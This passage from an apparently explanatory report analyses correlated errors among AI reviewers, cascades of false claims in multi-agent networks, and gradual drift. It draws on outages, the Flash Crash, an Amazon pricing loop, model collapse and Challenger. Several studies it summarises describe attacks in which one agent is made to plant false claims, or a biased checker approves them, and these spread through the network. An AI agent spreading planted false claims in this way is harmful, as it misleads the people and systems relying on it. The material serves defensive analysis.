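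|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.01 | 1 in 510 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 170 | 1 in 200 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |

Even a beta factor of 0.01 almost doubles the chance that an error gets past all three reviewers. At 0.5, adding seven more reviewers makes no visible difference. Two reviewers with nothing in common would do better than these ten, because only one error in 100 would get past both.

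IEC 61508 gives beta factors of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for electronics of diverse design. Ghanem and Al-Bander infer a value of about 0.46 for a panel of AI models from seven families, so the example's 0.5 is plausible. They treat their figure as an upper limit, because models can err together without sharing any component. Nancy Leveson and John Knight had already found this with 27 versions of a program that different people wrote independently to one specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later theorists explained that some inputs are harder to handle correctly, so separate programmers make mistakes on the same ones.

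The beta-factor model is also crude in assuming that a shared cause defeats every reviewer, when it might defeat only two of the three.

### What AI systems share

| Shared dependency | How it could cause simultaneous failures |
|---|---|
| Base model | An update changes how every product built on the model reads a refund policy |
| Training data | Models from different developers learn the same outdated fact |
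| Tools and data sources | A search tool gives every agent the same incomplete page |
| Safety filters | One disguised request gets past the filter in every product that uses it |
| Cloud services | An outage stops an agent and its backup together |

A company can overlook such a dependency because it buys the products under different names. Suppose the retailer adds a second agent, from another developer, to check the first one's refunds. If both read the refund policy through the same out-of-date search index, they will agree on the wrong refund. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that copies of the final agent in a chain cannot catch an error that every copy receives from an earlier stage. People can be a shared dependency too, as Waymo's remote assistants were during the San Francisco power cut.

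Suppliers do not always disclose what their products contain, so Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that an auditor who cannot find out what two systems have in common should not rate them as independent. A finding by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* supports this caution. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, yet Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were directly related.

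### The AWS outage of October 2025

Cloud services are a clear example of a shared dependency. A fault disrupted the Northern Virginia region of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 until 2:20 p.m. the next day, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. For almost the first three hours, the database service DynamoDB returned more errors than usual. From 5:30 a.m. until early afternoon, customers also had trouble with some load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers.

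A hidden defect in the automated system that manages entries for AWS's DynamoDB database in the DNS, the internet's address book, triggered the outage (InfoQ, 2025). Programs could no longer find the database, and because other AWS services relied on it, customers also had difficulty starting new virtual servers. Amazon's video and music streaming and the messaging service Signal failed for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

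This defect could affect a business that had not chosen DynamoDB itself but used a service that depended on it. The business's parts list would show a messaging service and a payment service from two suppliers, but not that both relied on one database in Virginia. There had been a warning four years earlier, when a malfunction in the same region also began with DNS errors and took other companies' services offline (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

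After the outage, engineers debated whether to run their services in several regions or leave the public cloud. A second region costs money every month and helps only if nothing in it depends on the first.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Shared dependencies can also do harm while every system is running. In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the whole harvest if every field holds the same crop. Much of the later research builds on a 2021 article by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that a shared algorithm can make society worse off even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

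When two firms hire from the same pool of applicants and each ranks them in its own way, the second may spot a good candidate whom the first underrated. If both use the same algorithm, a good candidate it underrates has no second chance, and neither firm benefits from the other's judgment. A firm that tests only its own hiring would still find the shared algorithm better than its old method, so component-focused analysis would miss this loss.

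Kim and colleagues simulated such a market with real résumés and job descriptions and 20 language models. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the jobs, so the full 20 percent cannot be counted as harmed.

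Kim and colleagues then let each firm fill one job and each applicant accept one offer. Among the markets that used language models, firms hired the best candidates when they used the latest models, even though these models made similar mistakes. Firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. But in that case, the applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better, because applicants with offers tended to have several to choose from. Monoculture therefore harms some people and benefits others, so an analyst has to consider its effect on each group.

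### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues also compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42 percent of the time on average, compared with 13 percent if each had picked a wrong answer at random. In a second collection, with 71 models and fewer options per question, the figures were 60 and 33 percent. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A buyer who picks the two most accurate models therefore tends to get two that make similar mistakes.

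Random guessing is a low standard, because some questions have a tempting wrong answer. Suppose a question has nine wrong options and 70 percent of the models that get it wrong fall for the same one. Two unrelated models that are both wrong will then agree about half the time, compared with one time in nine if they guessed. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this. For each pair among 38 models, they estimate from the other 36 how strongly each question attracts models to the same wrong answer. They then calculate

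κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

so that 0 means no more agreement than expected and 1 is the maximum. Over ten sets of test questions, the average stayed above zero even for the most dissimilar pairs, at 0.09, and was 0.17 for the most similar. Tempting answers therefore explain some of the agreement but not all of it.

The correction is useful for deciding which two models to combine, but less useful for estimating how often a panel will fail. If all 38 models fall for the same trap, perhaps because they learned from the same data, the formula treats their agreement as expected. But the retailer loses the same amount whether its reviewers share an unusual weakness or fall for a trap that catches every model.

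A more direct measure for a panel is the correlation between its members' errors, which is 1 if two models err on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. Guneet Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge the logical relation between two sentences. There were 1,000 such items, each with labels from 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent models would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The average error correlation ρ was 0.39. A standard formula from survey research converts this into a number of independent votes:

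n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 · 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. In two other datasets, the best model beat the panel. Guneet Kohli sorted the items by how much people disagreed about them and found that difficult items explained only 7 to 14 percent of the panel's shortfall in the main dataset and up to about a third elsewhere.

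Newer models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The majority vote of the three models was right 93 percent of the time, compared with about 98 percent for three independent judges of the same accuracy.

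A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, 21 AI judges amounted to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. The formula measures how much evidence the votes contain, but a panel's accuracy also depends on how good its members are.

The highest correlations come from forecasting, but they are the hardest to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The outcomes were already known, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Spiro flagged 27 percent of the questions as probable leaks, but excluding them barely changed the average correlation.

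Spiro's way of measuring error is a greater problem. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would make identical errors, giving a correlation of 1, although neither had expressed a view. Part of the measured correlation therefore reflects the uncertainty of the questions. Spiro also found no sign that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters on the site, but the test was too small to detect a weak effect.

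### AI-run investment portfolios

Millions of investors who take advice from the same model might sell together and deepen a crash. Saurabh Kohli (2026) tested this in a simulation in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*. Each client has an agent that forms a view of 20 US stocks, checks the client's risk and trades. The stocks' underlying movements come from real returns between 1990 and 2022, and the agents' trades also move the prices. One provider serves about 80 percent of the clients, which matches the leading chatbot's share of use.

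With these shares, the clients have about as many independent opinions as two investors would. Perfect diversity among providers would raise that number only to 3.5, because different models tend to agree. Yet spreading the clients evenly over ten providers barely changed the worst market-wide falls caused by the agents. An agent that likes one stock usually buys it by selling others, so a shared opinion moves money around within the market.

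The market-wide selling came mainly from automatic safety rules. Many agents cut their clients' holdings when prices become volatile, and because they respond to the same volatility, they do so on the same day. Each rule is sensible for its client, but together they push prices down further. Varying the rules' settings between clients reduced the worst falls by 52 percent. Adding slower selling and a cap on the agents' trading brought the reduction to 63 percent, at no measurable cost to clients.

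Saurabh Kohli concludes that concentration on a few models drives crowding, in which many clients buy or sell the same stocks at once. The simulation supports the broader claim that shared opinions drive crowding, since making advice more personal reduced it by 10 to 15 percent. Dependence on one provider seems to matter less. Diversifying providers reduced crowding by 5 percent when agents bet heavily on their opinions, but by 1 percent, within the margin of error, when they bet cautiously.

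Concentration mattered when only one provider gave bad advice. False information caused a fall of 1.05 percent when it reached only the dominant provider, and 0.19 percent when it reached only a provider serving a tenth of the clients. When it reached every provider, the fall was about the same however the clients were distributed.

The percentages are uncertain because the simulated agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, and because the simulation leaves out traders who might buy when the agents sell. The simulation still illustrates the risk of stopping at the most obvious shared component. An analyst who found the dominant model and recommended more providers would have left the synchronised rules in place.

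### What diversity gains and costs

Sharing a base model can remove much, but not all, of the financial benefit of running many agents. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calculates how much capital an operator needs to cover agents' recoverable losses at the 99 percent level. The operator needs $2,245 for a single agent, but $153 per agent for a fleet of 256 independent agents, because losses average out across the fleet. If the 256 agents share a base model, the operator needs $782 per agent.

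Buying models from several developers does not ensure that their errors are independent. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated among leading models from different providers (0.42) as among different Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between leading models and small open-weight models was only 0.07. A panel that mixes these two groups therefore provides more independent evidence, but the small models make more mistakes.

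| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Independent votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 11 | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

On these 400 cases, the three strongest models did better than the mixed panel. On a second set of 300 cases about safety, the mixed panel did best, scoring 71.3 percent against 68.0 percent for the three strongest models. Diversity seems to help most when no model is clearly better than the others.

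Majority voting can also protect a buyer who does not know which model is best from relying on a weak one. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models extract official hazard statements from web pages about chemicals. On the chemicals with several statements, the best model made no errors in 70 runs, the second failed in 7 of 69 and the weakest in 30 of 70. The majority vote failed once. With only nine chemicals in the test, the small difference between the vote and the best model may be due to chance.

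Voting adds a part that can fail, namely the program that combines the answers. If v is the probability that this program fails and Φ the probability that at least two of the three models fail, then Tunctürk and colleagues give the failure probability of the whole system as

v + (1 − v)·Φ

This can never be lower than v, however many models vote. By their calculation, a combining program that failed on 5 percent of tasks would cancel most of the vote's advantage over the second-best model.

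Ordinary deterministic software may provide a more independent check on an agent than another model would. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend it for the most important checks. For example, a short program that rejects any refund above the purchase price shares no training data with the agent, and a persuasive message cannot change its rule. But the program and the agent can still rely on the same faulty data source or the same mistaken instruction from the person who configured both, and the program checks only for problems its author anticipated.

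The retailer can also measure how often its reviewers miss the same errors. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find shared mistakes. Suppose the retailer plants 200 known errors among its refunds and each of three reviewers misses 20. If their misses are independent, the expected number of errors that all three miss is 0.2, so probably none will get through. If half of each reviewer's misses have a cause common to all three, about ten will get through. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, which is difficult for kinds of error that nobody at the company has yet noticed.

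## Cascades and feedback loops

An error that gets past all three of the retailer's reviewers may spread. Suppose a customer-service agent writes in a shared file that customers can return goods within 60 days, when the true limit is 30. Other agents read the file, and some repeat the claim in their own notes. The total damage depends mainly on the growth factor, R, the average number of further wrong outputs each wrong output causes.

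### The growth factor

The first error causes R others on average, those cause R² more, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the expected total, including the first error, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

At 1 or above, the sum has no finite limit, and the cascade ends only by chance or when no agents are left to affect.

| R | Expected total after 10 steps | Expected total in the long run |
|---|---|---|
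| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 8.6 | 20 |
| 1 | 11 | No limit |
| 1.5 | 171 | No limit |

Small changes in R matter most when R is close to 1. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the long-run total by 11 percent, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total.

In a network of agents, R is the number of agents that read an output multiplied by the probability that a reader repeats an error in it. If five agents read each output and each repeats an error 18 percent of the time, R is 0.9, and a sixth reader raises it to 1.08. A test of one agent can measure the 18 percent, but the number of readers depends on how the company connects its agents. Adding the sixth agent would not change the FMEA rows for the first five.

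Because R is an average, a single trial can be misleading. If R is 1.5 and many readers decide independently, about 42 percent of cascades die out by chance. A tester who planted an error three times would have a 7 percent chance of seeing it die out every time.

Each part of a feedback loop has a gain, the factor by which it multiplies a disturbance passing through it. The product of the gains is the factor by which the disturbance changes on each trip round the loop. If one part doubles a disturbance and the next cuts it to 40 percent, the product is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the disturbance fades. If the second part cuts it only to 60 percent, the product is 1.2, and the disturbance grows by 20 percent on every trip.

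Most networks contain many loops at once. Suppose each of three agents carries 90 percent of its own error into the next round by rereading its notes, and also picks up 10 percent of the error of each of the other two. An agent working alone would lose a tenth of its error per round, but in the group the error grows by a factor of 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1 per round. For less regular networks, the growth factor is the spectral radius of the matrix of link strengths.

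*Contagion Networks* (2026) reports such a table for three language models that evaluate work and pick up one another's preferences. Every link was below 1, but the spectral radius was 1.296. The paper attributes the growth to preferences that circulate from model to model. Circulation can explain only a small part of it, because the strongest link between two models was 0.163, and a preference passed through three links of that strength would shrink to less than half a percent of its original size. The spectral radius can reach 1.296 only if at least one model also keeps nearly all of its own preference from round to round.

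### The $23.7 million book

In April 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how the prices kept rising and revealed two automatic rules. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the seller bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's. The growth factor for one round was therefore

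0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

and both prices rose by about 27 percent each time. The table applies the two rules to the first price that Eisen's colleague saw.

| Step | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,730,046 | $2,198,177 |
| profnath undercuts | $2,194,440 | $2,198,177 |
| bordeebook adds its margin | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 |
| profnath undercuts | $2,783,492 | $2,788,232 |
| bordeebook adds its margin | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 |

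The last figure is within two dollars of a price that Eisen recorded, $3,536,675.57, so the multipliers are right.

Both rules made commercial sense. A seller with one copy might want to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen suspected that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy profnath's if a customer ordered, so it had to charge more than profnath to make a profit. If each company had tested its rule against a competitor with a fixed price of $100, profnath's program would have listed the book at $99.83 and bordeebook's at $127.06, and neither price would have changed after that.

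The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. If the climb had begun at that level, it would have taken about 51 rounds, or seven weeks at one round a day. The case probably did little harm, because buyers could still get a cheap used copy. A maximum price in either program would have ended it early. A minimum can matter just as much, since two sellers that both used profnath's rule would have driven the price down by a third of a percent per round, even below what the book had cost them. (Pricing agents can also keep prices high by learning not to undercut one another, which requires no runaway loop.)

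### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. The S&P 500 share index and its E-mini futures dropped by more than 5 percent within minutes, according to IFM (2011). These futures are contracts that let investors bet on the index or protect themselves against a fall. The two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, investigated jointly, and Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote their official account at length in *The Flash Crash*.

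| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 of them; other traders buy futures and sell shares, which spreads the fall to the stock market |
| 2:45:28 | Buyers' standing orders cover fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 percent of the level that morning; the exchange pauses E-mini trading |
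| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon begins to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities take place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price |

The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within moments, bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them on. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts but seldom held more than three or four thousand, according to the official account quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The extra trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It used volume as a sign of willing buyers, but the regulators considered that sign unreliable in a volatile market.

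The strength of this loop depended on how often contracts changed hands. Let m be the number of contracts traded in the market for each one the program sells, including that sale. The gain is then 0.09·m. If m is 5, the gain is 0.45, and the program ends up selling 1/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 1.8 times as fast as it would without the feedback. The selling runs away only if m exceeds 11. Below that level, the volume rule could speed up the selling but could not produce a crash by itself.

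Stop-loss orders created another feedback loop. Many small investors had placed these orders, which automatically sell a share when it falls to a set price. The falling market triggered them, and the sales pushed prices down further.

The official account does not name the fund company, but news reports identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. The firm replied that it was only one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that the firm also said its 75,000 contracts were about 1 percent of the 5.7 million traded that day and that the market normally absorbs such trades easily.

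The 1 percent figure makes the order look smaller than it was, because volume counts a contract again each time a trader passes it on. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net holdings of the high-frequency traders and market makers never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. But the firm is right that the same program might well have done little damage in a calm market, so a test on an ordinary day would not have revealed the danger.

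Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before, so the fastest programs were apparently operating normally. The slower market makers did change their pattern. This finding is not independent of the official account, because all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the regulators drew on an early version of the study.

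Others emphasise different causes. Easley and colleagues found abnormal order flows hours before the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the trading that normally keeps the E-mini's price in line with that of a matching share fund may have broken down. In 2015, US prosecutors charged the British trader Navinder Sarao with placing large orders he meant to cancel, and argued that these had contributed to the crash. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concludes that there was "no one culprit", because bad news from Europe had made traders nervous and buyers scarce before the program started.

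### False claims in networks of AI agents

Companies that connect AI agents can create similar cascades. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a personnel agent that works with computer access and payroll agents to set up new employees. If the personnel agent records the wrong start date, the other two will probably act on it. Shared storage can turn this chain into a loop. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents may store an unchecked claim and later reuse it as a premise. For example, the personnel agent might later look up the start date in the payroll records and treat its own error as confirmation of the date.

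*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) measures how the number of links changes the growth factor. The researchers connected six agents running the language model grok-4.3 in three ways and gave them 36 invented questions, each with two possible answers. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability of 74 to 90 percent. The researchers planted a false answer in one agent, and its neighbours received that answer with a stated reliability of 80 percent. On 12 of the questions, they tracked the spread of the false answer to its end.

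| Links per agent | Neighbours that adopted the claim (average) | Share of exposed neighbours | Share of the other five agents in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1/3 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1/3 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1/3 | 33% |

A neighbour was equally likely to adopt the claim in all three networks, so the extra links alone raised the growth factor above 1. Still, only a third of the other agents adopted the claim, because the rest had sources at least as reliable. The growth factor describes how a cascade starts, but the cascade's final size also depends on how many agents are susceptible. The agents followed the stated reliabilities exactly in all 420 decisions, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but does not measure how often ordinary mistakes spread.

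*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) measgures how false claims spread between agents using R, the average number of new false claims that each one directly causes. Six agents built on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds and read one another's answers. Without interference, R was 0.34, so a false claim led to about 1.5 false claims in total, including itself. When one agent was made to plant false claims, R rose to 1.04. Under attack, R was 0.86 in a ring, 1.13 when every agent was linked to every other, and 1.21 in a network with a few highly connected hubs. The figure for ordinary mistakes is reassuring for a small group, but it would rise to about 1 if each agent had three times as many readers and they stayed equally likely to adopt a claim.

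Agents that work on a shared project may be more vulnerable than agents that answer separate questions. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the first agent in a project instructions that included an outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of the six popular agent frameworks they tested, every agent eventually relied on the notice, even in some projects where one agent was assigned to review the others' work.

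Xie and colleagues model the spread with three quantities. β is the probability that an agent adopts a claim when it reads it, δ is the probability that the agent drops the claim in a given round, and ρ is the spectral radius of the network. If every agent has the same number of links, ρ equals that number. A claim that few agents hold will spread if

β·ρ > δ

Their estimates of δ range from 0 to 0.025, which means that agents hardly ever dropped the notice once they had adopted it.

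These results probably overstate the danger of an ordinary mistake, because agents have good reason to trust their instructions. A plain false claim inserted as an ordinary message usually reached the final product in fewer than 12 percent of runs.

Where a message starts matters as much as the number of links. In the LangGraph framework, a supervising agent exchanged messages with several workers. The notice reached every agent if it started with the supervisor, but only 9.7 percent of agents if it started with a worker, because it had to get past the supervisor first. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern when agents based on Gemini-3.5-Flash chose their own links. False answers spread quickly from central agents but often did not spread from agents at the edge. True answers also spread better from the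 centre, so a company benefits from putting its most reliable agent at the centre.

The rule that a factor below 1 is safe does not hold for a one-way chain, because a claim can reach the end of the chain before it dies out. Each output has only one reader, so R cannot exceed 1. Xie and colleagues estimate β at 0.92 for one layered network. In a chain with that value, the claim would reach the fifth agent with a probability of 0.92⁴, or about 72 percent.

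Published figures for "error amplification" do not always measure such cascades. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. It reports that errors grew 17.2-fold in groups of independent agents and 4.4-fold in groups with a coordinator that checked the results. But the independent agents exchanged no messages, so the 17.2-fold figure must reflect uncaught errors that went straight into the final result, not errors that spread between agents. Error amplification also did not help to predict how well a group performed once the researchers accounted for other factors, such as coordination overhead.

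Removing links between agents also limits the spread of correct information, which travels over the same links as errors. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, forced one of six GPT-3.5 agents to give a wrong answer. The effect on the group's answer was up to 19 percent smaller in a chain than in a fully connected network. But when they gave one agent the right answer to a question the group had got wrong, it helped more in the fully connected network. Networks of medium density answered most accurately.

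Niu and colleagues calculate when a network of agents can be accurate without letting errors spread out of control. In their example, 32 agents each judge correctly 65 percent of the time and take a majority vote with their neighbours. Each agent needs at least 16 neighbours to reach 90 percent accuracy. If an agent adopts one in three of the false claims that reach it, R is 0.64 with 16 neighbours and stays below 1 with up to 24. If it adopts two in three, R is already 1.28 with 16 neighbours, so no network meets both requirements. The calculation assumes independent judgments, so agents that share a model would need more neighbours or could not reach 90 percent at all.

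### Model collapse

A much slower loop runs through training data. Language models learn from text on the internet, and earlier models wrote some of it. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that when each model learns only from the output of the one before, rare content disappears first and the text eventually becomes nonsense. They called this process model collapse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

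The growth factor R helps explain why rare content disappears first. Suppose one document in a training set of 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and the model writes 1,000 new documents to train the next model, with topics on average as common as before. The expected number of mentions is again one, so R is exactly 1. But the actual number varies, and about 37 percent of the time it is zero, which leaves no mention of the disease in the training data of any later model in the line. After ten generations, the chance that the disease has vanished is about 84 percent. A topic that started with 100 mentions would almost certainly survive. A developer who compared each model only with its predecessor would see a small loss each time.

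The experiment was severe because most of its runs discarded the original text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, studied what happens if developers keep the real data and add the generated text to it. In a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each data set replaces the last, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its first value if the data accumulate. In the rare disease example, accumulation keeps the original document in the training set, so the mention cannot disappear.

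Developers can keep their old data, which makes complete collapse unlikely. But old data do not cover recent events, and for those events a new model may depend more on pages that other models wrote.

### What limits growth, and when it backfires

A check that catches a share c of the errors at each step lowers the growth factor from R to R·(1 − c). With R at 1.67, as in the fully connected grok-4.3 network, catching just over 40 percent of the errors would bring the factor below 1. But the check has to catch the kind of errors that spread, and a checking agent that runs on the same model as the others may miss most of them.

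Jamshidi tested several protections under attack. Checking claims against outside evidence was the most effective single measure, cutting the rate of false claims from 11.8 to 8.9 percent. But when the checker was biased towards accepting false claims, R reached 1.21, its highest value in any attack. The agents treated the checker's approval as evidence. Jamshidi also tried shutting out agents that made too many false claims. The strictest setting produced the fewest false claims but excluded about two of the six agents on average, and the group's accuracy was 84.1 percent, compared with 86.7 percent at the best setting.

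Xie and colleagues check the messages between agents with a program that splits each one into individual claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. The program sends back claims that contradict the record and marks new ones as uncertain until someone verifies them. In the team's tests, this kept false claims out of the final result in at least 89 percent of runs.

Limits work without detecting errors. A maximum price would have stopped the two booksellers, and a cap on vouchers would stop the shopping agent. A limit on messages can also make extra links harmless. Niu and colleagues prove that R does not depend on the number of links if each agent divides a fixed amount of communication among its neighbours and all agents are equally susceptible.

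A circuit breaker stops activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. During the Flash Crash, the futures exchange's breaker tripped because the next trades would have moved the E-mini by more than six index points. For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. Prices then steadied, although the timing does not prove that the pause caused this. A breaker cannot distinguish a runaway loop from important news. According to Interactive Brokers, the same exchange's price limits paused trading in share-index futures several times on 9 April 2025, after the US announced a pause in tariffs.

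A circuit breaker can make matters worse if it covers only part of a system. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some falling shares in 2010, computers sent the orders to other exchanges, where there may have been fewer buyers. About two minutes after the New York exchange slowed trading in the consulting firm Accenture, its shares traded on another exchange for one cent. This account comes from CME Group, which runs a futures exchange and had an interest in showing that the problem lay outside its own market. One of its three examples, the manufacturer 3M, does not fit, because 3M's shares hit their low before the New York exchange slowed trading in them.

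A safeguard for one participant can also increase the growth factor for everyone else. A stop-loss order limits one investor's loss by selling into a falling market. The robotaxis that waited for confirmation in San Francisco each followed a safety rule, but together they lengthened the queue.

Delays have mixed effects. A pause between an agent's decision and its action gives people time to intervene, but a correction based on old information can overshoot. Suppose a stock-control agent finds ten boxes too many and cuts its next order by the full surplus. With up-to-date counts, the surplus is gone after one day. If the agent works from the previous day's count, the surplus runs

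10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10, …

and swings between glut and shortage for ever. An agent that corrected for more than the whole surplus would make the swings grow. If it corrected for only half, they would die out within about a week. When information arrives late, a weaker response can therefore be the safer one.

False claims, by contrast, should be corrected as early as possible. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, a correction at the second step followed one round of work based on the false notice, while a correction at the sixth step followed 3.9 rounds. By the sixth step, other agents had built plans and code on the notice, so someone had to find and redo that work too.

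## Harm that accumulates without a triggering event

Harm that accumulates from small, acceptable changes can be hard to correct early because no triggering event draws attention to it. Model collapse can build up this way.

The classical methods cannot represent harm that accumulates without a triggering event. An FMEA row requires a part that fails, an event tree requires an initiating event, and a fault tree requires a top event that either happens or doesn't. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control over AI as a risk without a single defining event, but its chart of the risk still consists of events, including "AI displaces human labour", a change that would take years.

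According to *Why digital health fails silently*, hospital staff develop workarounds for awkward software, and incident reports often record only the moments when a workaround fails, not the months when staff used it instead of the official procedure.

### A moving baseline

Suppose the retailer's team tests each new release of its refund agent on forged claims. A release passes if it catches at least 98 percent as many as the previous release. The first release catches 90 in 100. If every later release loses the full 2 percent, the number caught after n more releases is

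90 · 0.98ⁿ

| Releases after the first | Forged claims caught per 100 | Missed per 100 | Loss since the first release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 0% |
| 1 | 88 | 12 | 2% |
| 5 | 81 | 19 | 10% |
| 10 | 74 | 26 | 18% |
| 20 | 60 | 40 | 33% |

After 20 releases that each passed testing, the agent catches a third fewer forged claims than it did at first and misses four times as many. Every test report is correct. If the team had also capped the total loss since the first release at 5 percent, the third update would have failed.

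Chance makes the loss from one release to the next even harder to detect. With 500 forged claims in each test, the results of two equally good releases will often differ by about two percentage points, roughly as much as the first real loss. The total loss of 30 points is clear only to someone who compares the latest release with the first.

This is the worst case the rule allows. In practice, some releases would bring improvements that might cancel the losses from others. A steady decline usually needs pressure in one direction, such as a bonus for paying refunds quickly.

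### Drift in organisations

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA's baseline for acceptable damage kept shifting before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had been eroding the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. After each sign of damage, engineers compared it with what the previous review had accepted, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. The backup seal held every time, and NASA waived its own requirements for the seals, according to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*.

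Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* attributes it to production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture. It happened again at NASA. Foam had been breaking off the shuttles' fuel tanks for years, and the agency had come to accept it before a piece fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

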